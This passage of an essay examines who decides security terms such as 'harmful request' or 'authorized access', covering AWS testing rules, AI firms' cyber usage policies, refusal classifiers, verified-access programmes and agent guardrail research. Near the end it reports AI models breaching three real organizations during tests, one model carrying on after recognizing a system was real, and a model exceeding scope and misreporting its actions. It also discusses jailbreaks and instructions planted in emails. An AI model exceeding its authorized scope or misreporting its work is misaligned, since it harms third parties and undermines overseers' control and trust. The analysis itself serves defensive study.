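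In the brothers' case, the missing property was that MEV-Boost's software must not reveal a block without a valid signature. Proving that the software had this property would have ruled out the method they used, but it would not have helped decide whether offering bait to a bot is fraud. Kudla's use of the written specifications suggests that a specification published for engineers to check the code against can also show a court what the designers meant to allow, although it can't show that a trader ever agreed to respect it.

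## Acceptable-use rules: deciding which security requests are harmful

Customers of cloud and AI companies accept an acceptable-use policy, which lists what they may not do with the service. The policy is written in ordinary English, unlike the code that controls money paid into a smart contract. The company writes the rules, decides whether a customer has broken them and can close the account. These rules are hardest to apply to security work, because defenders test their own systems by attacking them.

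AWS's policy, last updated in July 2021, has six prohibitions. The table shortens them and separates the parts a program could check from the parts it could not.

| Prohibited use | What a program could check | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or fraudulent activity | Very little | Which country's law applies, and whether the activity breaks it |
| Violating the rights of others | Whether a file matches one that somebody has reported | Whether the customer had a right to use it |
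| Threatening or promoting violence, terrorism or other serious harm | Whether certain words appear | Whether a text promotes violence or reports on it |
| Promoting child sexual exploitation or abuse | Whether an image matches a known one | What new material shows |
| Violating the security, integrity or availability of a network, computer or user | The number and type of connections | Whether the owner had agreed to them |
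| Sending spam | The number of messages and recipients | Whether the recipients had asked for them |

When AWS decides whether a customer has broken its acceptable-use policy, it may consider the customer's "ability and willingness to comply", including what the customer does to prevent and fix problems. AWS can therefore reach different decisions about two customers whose servers sent the same spam, which is sensible because one of them may have been the victim of a break-in.

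### Permission to attack one's own servers

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner orders to find its weaknesses. AWS (2016) advised customers to request permission before running one, because tests "can be indistinguishable from abusive behavior". Customers signed in to their main account and filled in a form, and AWS promised to respond within two business days.

AWS now lets customers test the security of the resources in their own accounts without asking. They may not test anyone else's resources or AWS's own services. A 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing* listed eight kinds of service that customers could test, including virtual servers and databases, and banned floods of traffic. Customers may not test Connect Customer, AWS's contact-centre service, because it is not on AWS's list.

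A program can apply most of these rules by looking up the service on the list, counting requests per second and finding which account holds the target. AWS is unusually well placed to do this because it rents out the servers and records who has each one. In many settings, deciding what counts as "your own resources" takes judgment, but AWS can look it up in its records, barring mistakes such as a former contractor's account that nobody has closed.

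Other parts of the policy still need human judgment. In the 2022 version, a testing tool could crash a running program "as necessary" for the test, but someone has to judge what was necessary. Under AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy*, customers can flood their own application to see whether it copes, as long as one of AWS's partner companies runs the test and follows the policy's terms. The packets in a permitted test could be the same as those in a forbidden flood. If somebody complains about a customer's test, AWS forwards the complaint and asks the customer to explain the cause, so it collects afterwards some of the information it used to ask for in advance.

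AWS has a separate rule for outsiders who look for flaws in its products. *Vulnerability Reporting* treats "Good Faith Security Research" as authorized and promises that AWS will not sue over it. Some of the conditions are nearly exact. Researchers may use only accounts that they own or have written permission to use, and they must report a problem within 72 hours of deciding that there may be one, though no log records that decision. Other conditions concern motive. The primary goal must be to make devices or services safer, and "stunt hacking" is excluded.

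In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court refused to make a user's purpose part of the test for exceeding authorized access. AWS can still make purpose a condition of its own promise, because an owner may attach any condition to permission to enter its systems. But it can give permission only for what it owns. Under the document containing that promise, a customer's consent to a test covers only that customer's accounts, and AWS cannot authorize research on anyone else's infrastructure.

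### One request, two senders

AI companies have to apply similar rules with much less information. Suppose somebody asks an AI model to "test whether the server at shop.example.com still has the Log4j flaw." The sender may be the shop's administrator, checking machines she has repaired, or an intruder looking for an unrepaired one. Both could send the same words, and the AI company, unlike AWS, has no record of who runs the server.

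The companies' written rules depend on that fact. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) effective from November 20, 2026 forbids the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", which includes "malicious or abusive cyber activity". The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids customers from discovering or exploiting weaknesses in a system "without authorization of the system owner". It exempts tests of systems that customers own or have the owner's permission to test, and work within authorized bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

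Asking the sender whether she owns the server helps little, because an honest administrator and an intruder would both say yes. Bellovin's evil bit has the same weakness, since it relies on attackers to mark their own packets as malicious. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a hacking campaign whose operators had presented their work to its model as legitimate security testing.

In other cases the company could know everything about the sender and still have to choose a standard. Suppose the employer with the keystroke recorder had asked a model to write it. One of Anthropic's rules forbids tools that monitor devices without the system owner's authorization. The employer owns the laptops, so that rule allows the recorder. Another rule forbids monitoring people's online activities or communications without their consent. The staff signed a contract that mentions the recorder, but they would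 dispute whether signing it counts as consent.

### From a written rule to a blocked request

Nobody at an AI company can read every request before the model answers, so the company has to turn its rule into a classifier, a program that sorts requests into classes. This takes four steps, each of which requires judgment. People write the rule and divide requests into classes, somebody labels examples of each class, a developer trains the classifier on them and decides how cautious it should be, and people review some of the results.

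Anthropic described its classes of security requests when it re-released the model Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Two of the classes are "dual use", meaning useful for both defence and attack.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, moving stolen data, sabotaging a power supply | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing programs that exploit a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to "known good actors" |
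| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Repairing known flaws, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The Log4j request is probably low-risk, because ordinary scanners can find that flaw. A request for help repairing the server would be benign, and a request to break in through the flaw would be high-risk. The class doesn't depend on who sends the request, so an administrator's request to break into her own server would still be high-risk, even though she is authorized to do it. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful work in that class differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

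Anthropic decided which uses to prohibit by comparing how much they help attackers with how much they help defenders. It admits that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but prohibits them anyway because they can do so much harm. It treats studying malware as benign but prohibits debugging it. These choices are reasonable, though another company could reasonably make different ones.

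Whether a security request counts as high-risk can change over time. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but lets it find many of those that they can. The same request about the same program can therefore be high-risk in March and low-risk in September because a competitor has released a better model. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and proposes rating their severity from 0 to 4. In its example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4j flaw would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

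### Two reviewers and a hundred requests

Labelling means applying the rule to particular requests. Developers usually check the labels by giving the same requests to two people and counting how often they agree. That count can mislead when harmful requests are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 requests and each call 10 harmful, with only 5 in common. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that both call harmless, so their agreement is 90 percent. But they agree on only 5 of the 15 requests that at least one of them called harmful.

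Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer had picked 10 requests at random. In the example *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance both would say "harmful" 1 percent of the time and "harmless" 81 percent of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.82, and κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Anthropic's description of its four classes gives neither the observed agreement nor κ, so an outsider cannot tell how consistently people apply them.

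Even a high kappa would not show that the labels are right. Both reviewers may label the Log4j request low-risk because the guidelines tell them to, without knowing whether an intruder sent it. Clear instructions, like the timetable behind CIC-IDS2017, can produce consistent labels without anyone finding out what happened.

When two reviewers disagree, a developer could learn why by giving them the missing fact, such as a letter in which the shop's owner agrees to the test. If they now give the same answer, they had been guessing differently about the sender, and a better record would help. If one still objects, perhaps because she thinks a model should never help anybody break into a payment system, they disagree about the standard, and someone at the company has to decide which view the classifier should learn.

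### The safety margin

A classifier estimates how much each request resembles the labelled examples it was trained on, which does not settle whether the request is harmful. Its developers choose the blocking threshold. Anthropic deliberately sets that threshold so that some harmless requests are blocked. It calls the zone containing these requests the "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

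An engineer could prove that the system never answers a request the classifier has labelled prohibited. The proof would be useful, because a programming mistake could otherwise let those requests through. But it would hold for any safety margin, including one so small that most attackers got through or so large that the administrator could not get help with her repairs.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a block by the classifier "does not by itself indicate a violation". The classifier uses a deliberately broad proxy for violations, and the company decides separately whether someone broke the rules. If it suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, or limit, suspend or close the account.

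Human review happens mostly at this later stage. OpenAI uses automated tools and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. In an update for OpenAI, Nimmo (2025) reported that since February 2024 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies, and that it bans the accounts involved. Investigators can compare many conversations from several accounts, which gives them much better evidence of purpose than one sentence about a server, but they usually see this evidence after the model has answered. OpenAI lets customers appeal, which helps when reviewers have misread something the customer can explain.

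### How often safeguards stop defenders

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the most advanced models, but it gave no figure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a September 1 post about the company's next model, gives figures for prompts that seek forbidden help with hacking. On a set of jailbreak tests of this kind, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent.

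This is a large improvement, but a model that refused every request about computers would score 100 percent. Judging the safeguards also requires knowing what share of legitimate requests they stop, which OpenAI did not report in the post. It expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

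Even with full access to the records, people would have to agree on what to count. Suppose a security team sends 1,000 requests, all for work that the systems' owners have approved. Anthropic would class 800 as benign, 150 as low-risk and 50, all penetration tests, as high-risk. Its classifiers block 8 of the benign requests, 60 of the low-risk ones and all 50 of the high-risk ones. Anthropic counts only blocks on benign prompts as false positives, so its rate is 8 out of 800, or 1 percent. The team would count all 118 blocks out of 1,000 requests, or about 12 percent. Both rates are correct, but only the team would call the 50 blocked penetration tests mistakes, because Anthropic intended its classifiers to block them.

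Whether Astra refuses a request no longer depends only on its wording. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, so a single refusal rate would average over customers who get different answers to the same request.

### Checking the person

When the same words could come from an owner or an intruder, a company can look at the sender instead. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Its April post, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), explained that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model, and announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers at the highest level could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses less security work.

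OpenAI wants to base admission on "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and to automate them over time, because it does not think a company should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic was more restrictive. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access that spring to its Mythos Preview model, which it considered too dangerous to release widely. A small hospital with one overworked administrator is more likely to get help under OpenAI's approach. But admitting more customers also raises the risk of admitting somebody who should not have access, and an automated identity check for thousands of people cannot examine any of them closely.

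OpenAI split its security access program into two levels in August. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking repairs, while Daybreak Red also covers offensive work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. OpenAI said it designed the model for Red to "reduce refusals for certain higher-risk, dual-use cyber tasks", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

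Astra needed a tighter limit because OpenAI decided it was the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's safety rules apply that label to a model that can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. They also apply it to a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In one assessment by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer.

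OpenAI therefore planned to reserve Astra's strongest security functions at first for a small group of "alpha testers", followed by members of Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) described the testers as partners and reported that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI earns money from the customers it approves as legitimate defenders, which is a reason to want outside checks on its decisions, although a serious attack by an approved customer would also do the company great harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) added that some of the safety work concerned Astra taking unauthorized actions by itself, which can happen even when the customer and the task are legitimate.

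Anthropic, meanwhile, had moved towards wider access, with stricter checks at each level. The rules of its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on October 6, 2026, set out three levels for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations | Photo identification, possibly with a live selfie, or business registration; a description of the work |
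| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users | Professional certificates, accreditation or published work; background checks on staff |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations, up to 25 users | Proof of authority to test such systems; a review together with the US government |

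The rules combine exact limits with judgments, as AWS's policies do. A program can count the users, and if an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose the extra access until the organization is back under the limit. A program can also check that the keys customers use to connect expire within seven days. The person reading a redacted test report has to judge whether it shows that a firm does honest work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

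Some prohibitions apply at every level, including those on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request "with stated malicious intent". The last catches only people who state their intent, but it is easy to enforce.

### What an identity check proves

A passport and a matching selfie are good evidence that a particular person opened the account. Anyone the company bans can't easily return under a new name, and if something goes wrong, the police know whom to ask. Business registration and professional certificates add evidence that a firm exists, that its staff know how to test systems and that it has a reputation to lose. People with a business, credentials and a reputation to protect are less likely to attack strangers, so the check probably makes approved requests much safer on average than anonymous ones.

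None of this shows who is typing now. The colleague who signed in at the sick employee's desk would have had the employee's verified status as well as her password. Anthropic reduces this risk by requiring stronger sign-in methods, and both companies want to keep records of what approved customers do. Anthropic requires customers in its programme to let it store their data, with an exception for some organizations. OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models for customers who don't let it keep their conversations, or who use the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about who is asking and why.

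A verified name also does not prove that the owner of shop.example.com has agreed to a test. When an organization applies for its own testing team, Anthropic asks it to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The confirmation therefore covers tests that nobody has planned yet. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider must also run a command that proves they administer the cloud account. This check is exact, but it does not cover the server they want to attack.

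An AI company could also ask the customer to place a random code on the server, as issuers of website certificates do. A program could check the code, and the administrator would pass within minutes. That would bring the AI company closer to AWS's position, but it would prove only that the customer controls the server, not that they have permission to test it. An employee may be able to change a web page without having the right to let outsiders attack the shop's payment system.

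Security firms complicate these decisions because the systems' owner, the tester and the AI company's customer may all be different parties. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a firm sells using its models. In what it calls a managed service, only the firm's staff may use the model, and clients receive a finished report without seeing the raw output. This keeps unverified people away from the model, but the firm must still find out whether its client owns the systems it wants tested.

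Suppose a bank hires an accredited firm to test its website. The tester has a verified identity, the right certificate and the bank's signed letter. During the work she asks the model to examine a server that handles the bank's payments but belongs to a supplier, which has not agreed to any testing. The request is unauthorized even though every check on her was accurate. The AI company could notice this only if it had the letter, a list of the servers the bank owns, and a person or program that checked both before each step.

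## AI agents: turning "stay within your permission" into a checkable rule

The bank's tester reads the model's answer before she touches a server, but an AI agent takes the next step itself. It acts through tools, which are functions in other programs that do things like look up a flight or send an email. Suppose a customer named Ana asks an airline's customer service agent to cancel ticket 4471. The agent's language model writes a line with the tool name cancel_ticket and the number 4471. An ordinary program reads the line and cancels the ticket.

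The airline can instruct the model to stay within the customer's permission, but models don't follow every instruction every time. An agent may also read emails and web pages by strangers, which can contain other instructions. An employee could approve each call, but would then be doing much of the agent's work. The airline can also install a guardrail, a check outside the model that runs on each call before it reaches the tool. Before cancelling, the guardrail looks up ticket 4471 in the airline's database. If the ticket belongs to the customer who signed in, and she hasn't flown any part of the trip, the guardrail lets the call through. Otherwise it blocks the call and returns an error to the model.

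The result doesn't depend on why the model made the call, so an engineer can prove that no cancellation goes through unless both conditions hold, just as the exam system could act only on requests in its policy table. The airline owns both the agent and the database, so it avoids the question of whose permission counts, which arose in Amazon's suit against Perplexity. But someone has to write each condition using information the guardrail can look up.

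### What eighty benchmarks ask of agents

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security or safety of agents to see how often researchers write such conditions down. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a way of scoring them, and developers tune their agents to do well on the popular ones.

Of the 80 benchmarks, 49 gave the agent no safety rules. Another 19 gave only goals with an undefined main word, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". Together these make up 85 percent. Only seven, or 9 percent, stated requirements that someone could check against the agent's actions, and the other five gave too little information to classify.

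Unstated rules can also be inconsistent. In CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for business assistants, one task expects the agent to refuse to say whether a sales lead is "qualified" because that would breach privacy, while another expects it to answer almost the same question. Hong and colleagues planned to write the missing rules for 20 benchmarks but gave up because such conflicts were common and no single rule could fit both tasks in a conflict.

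Five of the seven benchmarks with checkable requirements had rules that applied to every task, and all five tested agents with a narrow job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. This is understandable, because an airline can list what its agent may do to a ticket, but the maker of an agent that can use any website doesn't know what customers will ask it to do.

### Four kinds of requirement

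Hong and colleagues then went through the rules for three agents one by one. τ²-Bench tests an airline customer service agent, and CAR-bench tests a voice assistant in a car. MedAgentBench tests an assistant for medical records but had no safety rules, so the researchers used language models and an automated hazard analysis to write some. They set aside sentences that only gave information or that no agent could carry out, which left 126 requirements.

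Ordinary code could enforce 93 of these 126 requirements, or 74 percent: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical records. The requirements fall roughly into four kinds, depending on what determines whether they are met.

| What settles the requirement | Example | What can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the company's records | The agent may cancel a ticket only for the customer who owns it | A lookup before the tool runs |
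| What has already happened in the session | The agent may use no other tool until the customer has signed in | A record of earlier calls and confirmations |
| Where information goes | Other passengers' details must not reach the agent | A program that tracks data as it moves |
| The meaning or manner of what somebody says | The agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it | A person, or a model standing in for one |

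Simple checks, such as a lookup or a fixed confirmation screen, were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. The other five, all for the medical assistant, needed code that tracks the order of events or the movement of information.

The remaining 33 requirements mostly belong to the last kind. Some concern tone, such as a rule that a medical assistant must stay neutral. Others forbid the agent to make things up, or require it to ask about the customer before the trip. Suppose a customer writes, "Your delay cost me a night in a hotel. What are you going to do about it?" Two managers could disagree about whether she has explicitly asked for compensation. As a substitute, Hong and colleagues suggest code that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This would stop every unprompted offer, but it would also turn away a customer who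 wrote "I want my money back". They see the choice as a trade-off between the drawbacks of a rule and the risk that remains without it.

The 74 percent figure comes from a favourable sample. The researchers chose the airline and car benchmarks because their rules were checkable, and for the medical assistant they asked a model for verifiable rules. The figure also gives every requirement equal weight. An airline might lose more money from mistakes in applying the one vague rule about compensation than from mistakes in applying ten exact ones.

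### Task success with the rules in code

Hong and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without guardrails to see whether strict rules get in an agent's way. The agent's instructions contained the full rules both times. A violation here means the agent broke at least one rule that code could have enforced.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
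|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guardrails necessarily eliminated violations, because the same code defines a violation and blocks it. The agents also completed at least as many tasks with guardrails as without, which is more informative. The gains for the airline were small enough to be due to chance, but those for the car and medical assistants were statistically significant. The recorded runs suggest a possible reason: an agent without guardrails sometimes finished the task wrongly, whereas an agent whose call was blocked could read the error message and try something permitted.

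The check on ticket ownership compares the ticket's owner with the customer's identity, which the model itself supplied in the test. If that identity is wrong, the check can fail, so an airline would do better to take it from the customer's login. The guardrails for medical records covered only 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. Ten of the other 11 needed knowledge that a doctor could have supplied, such as the right dosage units for particular medicines.

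### Readers of the same policy

People can disagree even about whether an agent followed a written policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that human annotators who judged policy compliance on τ²-Bench agreed in only 65 to 74 percent of cases. Their labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. No automatic evaluator did better than a program that always answers "compliant". The paper proposes turning each clause into a condition that a program can check against the agent's actions, and marking the clauses that remain open to interpretation.

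Agreement is much higher when the question is only about permission and the evidence is provided. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios, each with one operation in four contexts. A refund, for example, might be permitted while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after she withdraws it. Three security experts gave the same answer for 186 of the 200 contexts. When the researchers encoded the rules formally, two contexts still had no definite answer because it was unclear whether the right person had issued an approval.

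Two of the eight automated reviewers tested, one a general language model and the other a model built for safety checks, classified all 160 test contexts correctly. A reviewer that looked only for harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, because a refund is not harmful in itself.

Reviewers can also be too strict. On a separate set of 1,215 requests with formal access policies, the general model was right 99.1 percent of the time. Adding the safety model as a second reviewer removed the one wrong approval but rejected 171 more lawful requests. Some guardrails also blocked operations only because they could not read the format of the reviewer's answer, so a count of blocked operations can overstate how well a reviewer works.

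### Rules about where data came from

A lookup can show that Ana owns a ticket, but not whether she or a stranger's email caused the agent to act. CaMeL, a 2025 design, addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from. Hong and colleagues describe it as separating control flow, the steps the agent takes, from data flow, the content that passes through those steps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an analysis of the design for business use, explains that CaMeL writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, labels inputs by origin, and applies policies when the agent calls a tool.

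Suppose a user asks her assistant to send some minutes to Bob, and the assistant finds an address for him in an email. The system labels the address with the email it came from. If its policy allows documents to go only to addresses that the user typed or saved in her contacts, it refuses to send the minutes, however convincing the email was. This helps with the problem of Hardy's compiler, which opened files without tracking whose authority it was using. But the system also refuses if Bob really has changed his address and wrote to say so, because the label records where the address came from, not what the user wants.

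*Operationalizing CaMeL* objects that even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse before they run, which prevents strong guarantees about how information moves. Better engineering could reduce this problem, but the system would still need a source for its policies.

*Environment Steering* (2026), a related approach that also controls the flow of data, gives most of that work to a language model. The researchers generated policies for ten tasks, corrected them by hand, and used some of them as examples for the model on the remaining tasks. For the request "Summarize patient Jane Smith's recent visit", the model wrote two policies for the final answer. One checked it against a blacklist, and the other forbade it to refer to other patients. The researchers concede that their policies may be too strict, too permissive, irrelevant or missing. The rule against mentioning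 other patients, for instance, could remove a relevant remark about Jane Smith's mother if the mother attends the same clinic. Their tests still suggest that the policies made the agents safer and more useful.

### Permissions written from the request

The maker of a general-purpose agent can't write all the rules in advance, so several research groups generate them from each request. Hong and colleagues are sceptical because a policy written by a model is open to the same model errors it was meant to guard against, and few users could write a policy that a program can check.

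In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how large those errors are. His system reads a task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the agent will need, such as reading a database or emailing somebody outside the company. It then issues only the predicted permissions that the user's department is allowed to hold. He tested it on 600 tasks at a fictional company, each labelled with the fewest permissions that would suffice. An independent expert agreed almost perfectly with the labels.

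On 100 test tasks, a small model that Noyan had trained for the purpose granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23 percent of them and withheld a necessary one in 21 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model given six examples, granted too much in 42 percent and too little in 11 percent. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10 percent of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. Neither model met both conditions at any setting he tried. By his weighted measure, the combined system still removed 84.4 percent of the risk of an agent that always holds every permission, compared with 27.9 percent for limits by department alone.

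These error rates come from comparing the predictions with labels based on the fictional company's written policy. They don't measure how often the permissions matched what a particular user meant to allow, because what a task needs is only a proxy for that, as with the serverless applications.

Other designs add formal checks to what a model writes. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules that limit the user's task to the fewest tools it needs, and the system adopts the rules only if a solver finds no way for them to break certain fixed security conditions. Amazon's Zelkova uses the same method, and both depend on whoever wrote the conditions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) starts from a company's written policy and has a model translate it into Datalog, a language for logical rules. The system checks that every requirement has a rule and that every rule matches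 a requirement. It then has each rule translated back into English without access to the original and compares the two texts.

Translating back should catch many slips, such as a dropped exception. But in another check, a model judges the agent's past actions, and the researchers acknowledge that this measures consistency with the model's own reading of the policy, not with an independent human specification. If the policy allows refunds for "serious" delays and the model always takes this to mean three hours, every stage could agree on three hours when the company's managers meant six.

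*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that most existing approaches leave the translation of requests into permissions to a single model call that nobody validates. One answer is to show users a plain-language summary of the proposed permissions and let them approve or narrow them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this as one of three research directions, along with templates approved in advance and a formal theory of what such requests mean, and notes that none of them yet has formal guarantees. Enforcing the rules is easier than producing them, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness", so a system can enforce a rule consistently even when the rule is wrong.

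### Asking the user

An agent could ask the user what she meant if no one else knows. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

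The people who wrote rules stopped about 40 percent of unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent for those who decided every case and 54 percent for those with a model's help. Only the difference between 40 and 60 percent was reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. None of the tasks required reading private data, so "never" would have been the perfect rule for it, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

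The study was a simulation, so nobody risked their own money or messages, and its four categories are coarse. Yan also defines "overreach" broadly, as any action the assigned task didn't require. Yet 98 of the 109 people asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, so they had authorized the call in the ordinary sense of the word. Yan distinguishes task authorization from personal preference, and this example shows how much the two can differ.

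Models seem fairly good at asking for approval when a rule tells them to. *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models a standing policy and a task. They acted without approval in only 2 of 600 cases where the policy required approval. When the policy let them act, they made the right choice only 73.5 percent of the time, though this varied a lot between tasks. Every unnecessary request takes the user's time, and Yan's results suggest that people approve many of the necessary ones too readily.

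A model could learn to predict the answers instead. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) did this for data-sharing decisions that participants made in invented situations. The predictions were right 85.1 percent of the time overall and 94.4 percent of the time when made with high confidence, but only 66.9 percent of the time when the system had no record of the user's earlier decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites this result as a reason to let models draft policies for people to edit, with the person keeping the final say. This seems sensible if people read the drafts more critically than Yan's participants read the assistant's requests.

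### Where the scope was written in two 2026 cases

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests were supposed to be sealed, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left them connected to the internet. The prompt, which was the only written scope, described the environment as a simulation without internet access. It set no limits on where the model could look for its target.

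After reviewing records of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic decided that the models had gone too far. Of the three affected organizations, the two it had reached by then had not noticed anything. None of the three had agreed to a test, so the access was unauthorized whatever the prompt said, but the text the models received did not mention this. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, an explanation that is also more comfortable for the company. It criticizes some of the models' conduct, including that of an older model that carried on after recognizing that a system was real. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. If the network had enforced a list of permitted machines, the limit would not have depended on what a model believed.

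In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization and for telling users accurately what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The scope was the tasks and limits that users set, and OpenAI judged from its own internal tests that the model exceeded it. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations. In some of these, anything not listed was explicitly out of scope, but the institute found that the model sometimes went beyond the list anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

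A program can check an agent's targets against a list of permitted targets, but users rarely supply one. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks, but sometimes carried on without asking permission or turned to outside services when that could be unsafe. Jain said that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. Suppose two users each ask an agent to turn their company's sales figures into charts, and it uploads the figures to an outside website that draws them. One user may be happy with the result, while the other may have thought it obvious that the figures should stay inside the company.

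## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a proof can cover

The agent that uploaded the sales figures did the same thing for both users, and only the users could say whether it had gone too far. Most security terms work in a similar way. A person or an institution decides whether the term applies, the decision is recorded, and engineers can prove things about the record. The table describes nine cases this way, and its last column gives whatever later overturned the decision or made it less useful.

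| Predicate | Who decides | Where the decision is recorded | What an engineer can prove | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program is a virus | Nobody, once Cohen had defined the word | The program's code | That a particular program does or doesn't copy itself | Most malware stopped copying itself |
| A network flow is malicious | The researchers who staged the attacks | Their timetable and list of addresses | That each label follows from an address and a time | Other researchers rechecked the packets |
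| An alert is a true attack | The site's analysts | Investigation reports and lists of exceptions | That a new exclusion silences only the records it describes | A hostile scanner turned out to belong to the team |
| A program is a threat | The antivirus company, and perhaps one day a jury | The company's detection list | That the scanner flags exactly what is on the list | Appeals courts let the program's maker sue |
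| A request is permitted | The system's owner | The access policy | That no action falls outside the policy | The contractor's job ended |
| Access is authorized | Judges | Statutes, rulings, and the owner's letters and settings | That a company's servers never contact the website | An appeals court sided with Perplexity |
| A withdrawal is legitimate | The code, under The DAO's terms | The code and the ledger | That the code never pays out more than a stated share | Ethereum's users rewrote the ledger |
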